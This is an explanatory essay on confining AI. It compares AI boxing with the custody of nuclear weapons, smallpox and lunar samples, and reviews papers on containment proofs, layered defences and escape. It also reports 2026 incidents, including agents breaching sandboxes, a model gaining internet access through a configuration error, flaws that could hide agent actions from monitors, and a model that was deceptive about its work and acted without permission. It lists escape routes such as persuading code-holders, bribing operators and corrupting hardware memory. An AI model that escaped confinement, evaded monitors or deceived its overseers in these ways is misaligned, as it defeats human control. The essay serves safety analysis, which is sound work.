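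The method works only if the list of who has the virus is correct. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found vials of smallpox that had been there for decades, and tests showed that some of the virus could still grow. A developer who kept its most dangerous model on only two machines would reduce its exposures in the same way. It would also have the same difficulty with forgotten copies, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI's staff at first overlooked in July 2026.

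### Samples from the Moon and Mars

Unlike the custodians of nuclear weapons and smallpox, NASA did not know whether what it held was dangerous when it quarantined the astronauts and rocks from the early Apollo landings. It quarantined them in case they carried organisms from the Moon, although most scientists thought this very unlikely.

NASA's quarantine against lunar microbes leaked. In 1969, the crew of Apollo 11 opened their capsule in the Pacific Ocean before they had been isolated. The historian Dagomar Degroot found in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023) that equipment also failed in the laboratory that received the samples, exposing workers to lunar material. NASA had put the astronauts' safety and the landing schedule first, and would not risk leaving three men shut in a capsule at sea to contain germs that probably did not exist.

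The breaches did no harm because the Moon has no life. The good outcome is therefore not evidence that the quarantine worked, just as a guard deserves no credit when a prisoner stays in an open cell because he does not want to leave.

In 2012, a European Science Foundation panel proposed that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle from Mars samples, as small as a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, should be below one in a million. The panel deliberately limited the chance of release rather than the chance of harm. Nobody can say how likely Martian life is, or how dangerous it would be, but engineers can at least analyse seals and containers. A developer unsure of an AI's intentions could set the same kind of limit on its escape, and decide how strong its confinement should be without first settling whether it was hostile.

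### Barriers, recapture and luck

| What is guarded | Numerical limit | Main safeguards | Breaches | What kept the harm down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in a billion per weapon's lifetime, and 1 in a million per accident | Coded locks, strong and weak links, two-person rule | Goldsboro, 1961 | One switch, and some luck |
| | | | Minot, 2007 | Locks, then a correct check at Barksdale |
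| Pathogens | None | Sealed laboratories, few sites, tracing of contacts | Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978 | Tracing and vaccination |
| | | | SARS, 2003–04 | Tracing and isolation |
| | | | Influenza, 1977 (origin disputed) | Luck, as many people were partly immune |
| Samples from other worlds | 1 in a million for releasing a Martian particle (proposed) | Sealed containers, quarantine | Apollo 11, 1969 | Luck, as the Moon has no life |

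Barriers did much to prevent disaster only in the nuclear cases. When pathogens escaped, people avoided disaster because they traced and contained the spread or because the pathogen was mild. Prisons similarly rely on the police to recapture fugitives and on most fugitives doing limited harm. If nobody could recapture an escaped AI, the smallpox and SARS escapes would be a warning, because laboratories with trained staff and special equipment still lost pathogens that others then had to contain.

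The nuclear record is more encouraging. In more than 75 years of custody, no weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. But for some of those years, the weapons were much less safe than officials believed. The designs that best justify confidence came after a series of accidents, any of which might have caused one. The weapons' custodians had the chance to learn from these accidents, as the prison service did after Blake's escape.

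### A captive that plans

Neither a weapon nor a virus tries to get out, a difference that matters most when applying the published probabilities to an AI. Walske's limits cover explosions due to "component malfunctions", so the one-in-a-million figures describe protection against fire, lightning and faulty wiring. For thieves and saboteurs, the Defense Department's published standard is to keep them out and, if that fails, to get the weapon back, with no stated probability of success. Even the most experienced custodians have not published a comparable figure for protection against an intelligent opponent, which a capable AI would be.

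Some of the safety devices in nuclear weapons would still be useful against an AI. A strong link locks after a single wrong signal, so an AI could not keep trying patterns until it found the right one. But strong links are meant to guard against accidents such as lightning strikes, and an AI might find out who knows the pattern and talk to them. A coded lock is safer than a guard only as long as the people who hold the code never deal with the AI or with anyone it has persuaded.

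Viruses sometimes change in ways that help them spread, but they do so by chance, not by studying the people tracing them. Those people also get help from patients, since someone with SARS wants treatment and will usually try to remember whom he has met. But someone running a copy of an escaped AI might be earning money from it, and the AI might offer him more to keep quiet.

Finally, custodians can leave these other things alone. A vial of smallpox virus can stay sealed in a freezer for decades, and a warhead can deter an enemy without leaving its bunker. When the United States stopped flying armed bombers around the clock, it gave up some readiness but kept its deterrent. An AI that nobody runs, though, is of little use to its developer, so most of the exposures come from the work the developer built it to do.

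## Is any way of confining an AI adequate if one escape is final?

Writers who think that no confinement is adequate for a sufficiently capable AI need premise 5 from the argument about prisons, that every feasible way of confining it would carry an intolerable chance of escape. The boldest attempt to support that premise comes from mathematics.

### A proof about all possible programs

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, builds on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Turing showed that no single procedure can take any program and any input and always work out correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof about containment has five steps:

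1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always works out, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* as a pure calculation, which harms nobody, and then does something harmful.
3. If *T* stops, the new program goes on to the harmful step. If *T* runs forever, it never gets there. So the new program harms people exactly when *T* stops.
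4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the harm checker could do what Turing proved impossible. No perfect harm checker can exist.

Alfonseca and his colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. No such strategy can exist, because it would need a perfect harm checker, which is also impossible. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that the AI could run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that it could harm people.

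The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. A perfect strategy must avoid both letting a harmful program run and blocking a harmless one. A custodian who blocks every unverified program makes only the second mistake. Turing's theorem does not rule out this policy, though the custodian gives up some benefits.

The theorem is also about all programs, while a custodian holds only one. A program that prints the date and then stops will clearly stop. The paper describes a similar puzzle about "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all, but mathematicians had identified those with fewer than five states. The paper presents this as a warning, because a superintelligence would be far more complicated than a five-state machine. That is a good reason to expect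 checking a superintelligence to be very hard, but the proof doesn't show that it is impossible for any particular one.

Engineers can prove that some restricted programs are correct, including programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and his colleagues doubt that this will help, because an AI that was useful against epidemics or climate change would need the state of the world as its input. They are probably right about an AI that acts freely in the world. But the custodian of a boxed AI may be able to verify the box instead of the AI. A device that passes only "yes" or "no" to a person is simple enough to inspect, however complicated the AI is. Inspecting the device would not remove the separate danger that the person acts on the answer in a harmful way.

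The paper acknowledges that in practice its result leaves an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The result therefore refutes any promise that the probability of failure is exactly zero, but it supports premise 5 only if zero is the only tolerable probability. If anything, the proof is a better argument against releasing an AI than against relying on confinement, since no general test could certify every harmless AI as safe to release.

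### One chance at the hardest case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collected statements from people who think superintelligence is controllable and people who think it is not, and found little rigorous argument on either side. He concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He thought this was not enough when humanity's survival was at stake, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety".

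That standard has the same weakness as Taleb and colleagues' rule about ruin. It gives no reason to prefer a box with a 1% chance of escape to one with a 20% chance.

Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it could also control weaker AIs. But a box that fails to hold a superintelligence might still hold a weaker AI, and Yampolskiy accepts that a program limited to playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Every AI that developers have confined so far lies between these extremes.

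He also argued that people may get several attempts at the easier cases but only one at the hardest. Yudkowsky has emphasised the same difficulty. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing. Yudkowsky was talking about giving an AI suitable goals, but the point also applies to confining one. On this view, the problem may well have a solution, but people may not survive long enough to find it by trial and error.

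Having only one chance does not make failure certain. The first crew to attempt a Moon landing succeeded, after earlier crews had rehearsed almost everything except the landing itself. But rehearsals are much less useful if the AI can recognise them, or if its abilities grow so fast that the last rehearsal was with a much weaker version. The argument from having only one chance is strongest in these two cases.

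Yampolskiy's survey also includes the argument that one safe AI would not make the world safe. Somebody could strip the safeguards from a copy, or build an equally capable AI without any, and distribute it so widely that nobody could withdraw it. This is a serious objection to relying on a single developer's box to protect everyone, but not a reason to expect that box to fail.

### Limited work below a threshold

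In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) agreed that any box will eventually fail, and proposed to stop using the AI before then. He modelled his plan on nuclear power stations, which have several levels of defence. Developers would first design the AI to be safe, then limit its abilities and shut it down if it turned against them. The next level would isolate it from the outside world, and the last resort would be some means of stopping the AI if it escaped.

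In his example, people consult an AI 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error each time, so they have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. To get more from each use, they could ask the AI to write a simpler program that searches for new drugs, and run that program as often as they liked. This reduces the number of risky uses only if somebody can check the program, because running code the AI wrote may let the AI out, as Arenamontanus warned in the Eclipse Phase discussion.

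Turchin also proposed keeping an AI's capability below a threshold. He guessed that people could safely confine an AI as capable as about ten people working together, while one as capable as more than 1,000 people would break through most defences. He admits the lower figure is intuition. Limiting the number of uses would not help with an AI above the threshold, because it might need only one use to escape. A custodian therefore has to know roughly where the threshold is, but Turchin says nobody knows this.

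Turchin calculates that if a custodian uses 30 measures, each with a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or only about 4%. But this assumes that the measures fail independently. If there were also a one-in-ten chance that the AI was clever enough to defeat all 30, the chance of total failure would rise to about 14%, and adding more measures of the same kind could never bring it below 10%. Turchin expected a superintelligence to defeat the whole system, so he recommended using the box to prevent anyone from creating one.

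*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) is about building a container to hold an AI while people test it. It gives the example of an AI trained to get the highest possible score at the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. The AI might use such a bug to reach the computer running the game, discover the internet, and start improving the low scores in other people's games. Its aim would be a better score rather than freedom, as it was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

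Their container would block unintended channels, keep records that the AI could not alter, and return the hardware to a clean state after each test. No software available in 2016 met all their requirements, though they thought developers could build a suitable container mostly from existing techniques. They also noted that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. The container therefore has to be strong enough to hold an AI much more intelligent than its testers expect.

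Some people would make containment the main strategy for AI safety. They argue that giving an AI the right goals requires near perfection, while even an imperfect box gains time. They also point out that the custodian sets the conditions of confinement, which can offset the AI's greater ability, much as a weak chess player can beat a much stronger one who starts with only a king.

The custodian does have an advantage but, unlike a chess player, may not know every move the opponent can make. Babcock and colleagues point out that a program can sometimes corrupt a computer's memory by performing a calculation that disturbs the hardware. A custodian who had not heard of this would not know that the AI could do it. Imperfect confinement also gains time only until the first escape. If that escape cannot be undone, one failure of confinement may be as disastrous as an AI with slightly wrong goals.

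An AI may also do harm through its advice while it remains confined. Turchin cites an example from the writer Stanisław Lem in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste to lower human fertility and relieve pressure on the environment. People would have to foresee the effect of such advice before following it, and confining the AI would not help them do that.

### Could a better box make things worse?

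Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk cannot prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend who gives it to her may turn a broken ankle into a death. They argue that AI safety measures could do the same, from four premises:

1. A failure will certainly happen.
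2. The more powerful people expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

They define "failure" as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so they would not count the attack on Hugging Face. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to give up.

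An optimist would reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people, and that each step closer to perfection is harder, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, the danger would sometimes outgrow it, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

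Whether a box reduces the expected harm from an AI can depend on when development stops. Suppose, as an invented example, that a first failure does one unit of harm if it happens in the first year, two in the second year, and so on. The yearly chance of failure is 50% without a box and 10% with one. If development continues until something fails, the expected harm is 2 units without the box and 10 with it. If development stops after three years, the expected harm is about 1.4 units without the box and 0.5 with it. The box lowers expected harm for any time limit up to seven years.

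The argument therefore depends on developers who never stop building more capable AIs. A developer who adds a limit like Turchin's can use confinement and still keep its AI's capability low, though the limit has to hold when a more capable AI looks profitable.

These figures count only the first small failure, but what happens afterward also matters. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. But a climber who falls starts again from the bottom, while a developer can resume with an AI as capable as the one that failed. If development carried on after each failure, the box would cut each year's expected harm to a fifth. Withholding safety measures helps only if an early failure makes people stop or teaches them something they would not have learned with the box in place.

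The argument is weakest for an AI whose escape would already be final. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if harm has a maximum, their reasoning applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might be fatal. Above that height, delaying the fall makes it no worse and gives people more time before it happens, including time to call off the climb. The argument is therefore stronger against boxing weak AIs, because people could recover from their escapes and learn from them.

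It is still a useful warning about behaviour. Turchin feared that owners of an elaborate box would try more dangerous experiments, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems safe will attract more money and so develop faster. Neither measured the size of these effects. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that some measures could both prevent a fall and soften it, as handles fixed to a rock face could for a climber. Slow connections and fewer copies would do the same for an AI.

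### The alternatives to a box

A custodian also has to compare a box with what would happen without it. Babcock and colleagues call containment "heavy" if it severely limits what people can do with the AI, for example by allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Such a box lowers both the chance of escape and the benefit. If it makes escape a tenth as likely and the AI a twentieth as useful, each unit of benefit carries twice the risk, so a society that wanted a fixed amount of work from the AI would be safer with the weaker box.

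Rivals complicate the choice. Turchin warned that effective boxing gives an advantage to less careful projects, and developers often say that somebody worse would take their place if they stopped. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 1% chance of escaping and a careless rival's has a 5% chance. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one escape is about 6%. If the careful developer withdraws and the rival's risk stays the same, the chance is 5%, so withdrawing helps slightly. Withdrawing does harm only if it raises the rival's risk above about 6%, perhaps because the careful developer's customers switch to the rival and their money pays for a more capable AI.

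Not building an AI leaves fewer places from which one could escape, just as destroying most smallpox stocks did for the virus. OpenAI has accepted in principle that not building one may sometimes be right. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AIs develop better AIs without people, until it can be done safely. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company's leaders wrote in November of that year that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

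### What developers did in 2026

Developers' decisions in 2026 are better evidence of whether they will stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the summer's breach. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

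The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says training restarted on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had blocked internet access, used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and fixed flaws that they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

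A developer can evidently pause, at least for a few weeks, though it gives something up by doing so. OpenAI's pauses removed some exposures to the risk of escape and gave it time to make later exposures less risky. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and it resumed with highly capable models.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Cancelling the release kept the model away from the public, but OpenAI still hoped to train new models from the same base, so the company itself would still be exposed to the risk of an escape.

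On 28 September OpenAI proposed a change that would come earlier in the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

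*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would review these documents. Someone from another team would write a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and any senior reviewer could veto the run. The dissent is a sensible way to look for flaws in a safety argument, since the person writing it has not spent months defending that argument. But all these people work for a company that loses money when training stops. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

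OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had begun using safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access. The company also concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that developers should not rely on sandboxing, its term for this kind of confinement, as their only protection. It now adds monitoring and evidence that a model behaves well. Turchin, and Babcock and colleagues, took a similar view, treating a box as one layer among several.

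On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the whole industry set limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. For the first limit, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor their models. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic had also delayed training new frontier models, by six weeks, but said that its decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

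Common limits would deal with rivals who confine their AI less strictly, and would stop AI capability from rising past an agreed level, but they need a measure of capability that everyone trusts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, so in early December 2026 a developer that wanted to cross a limit had no one else to ask for permission under the proposal.
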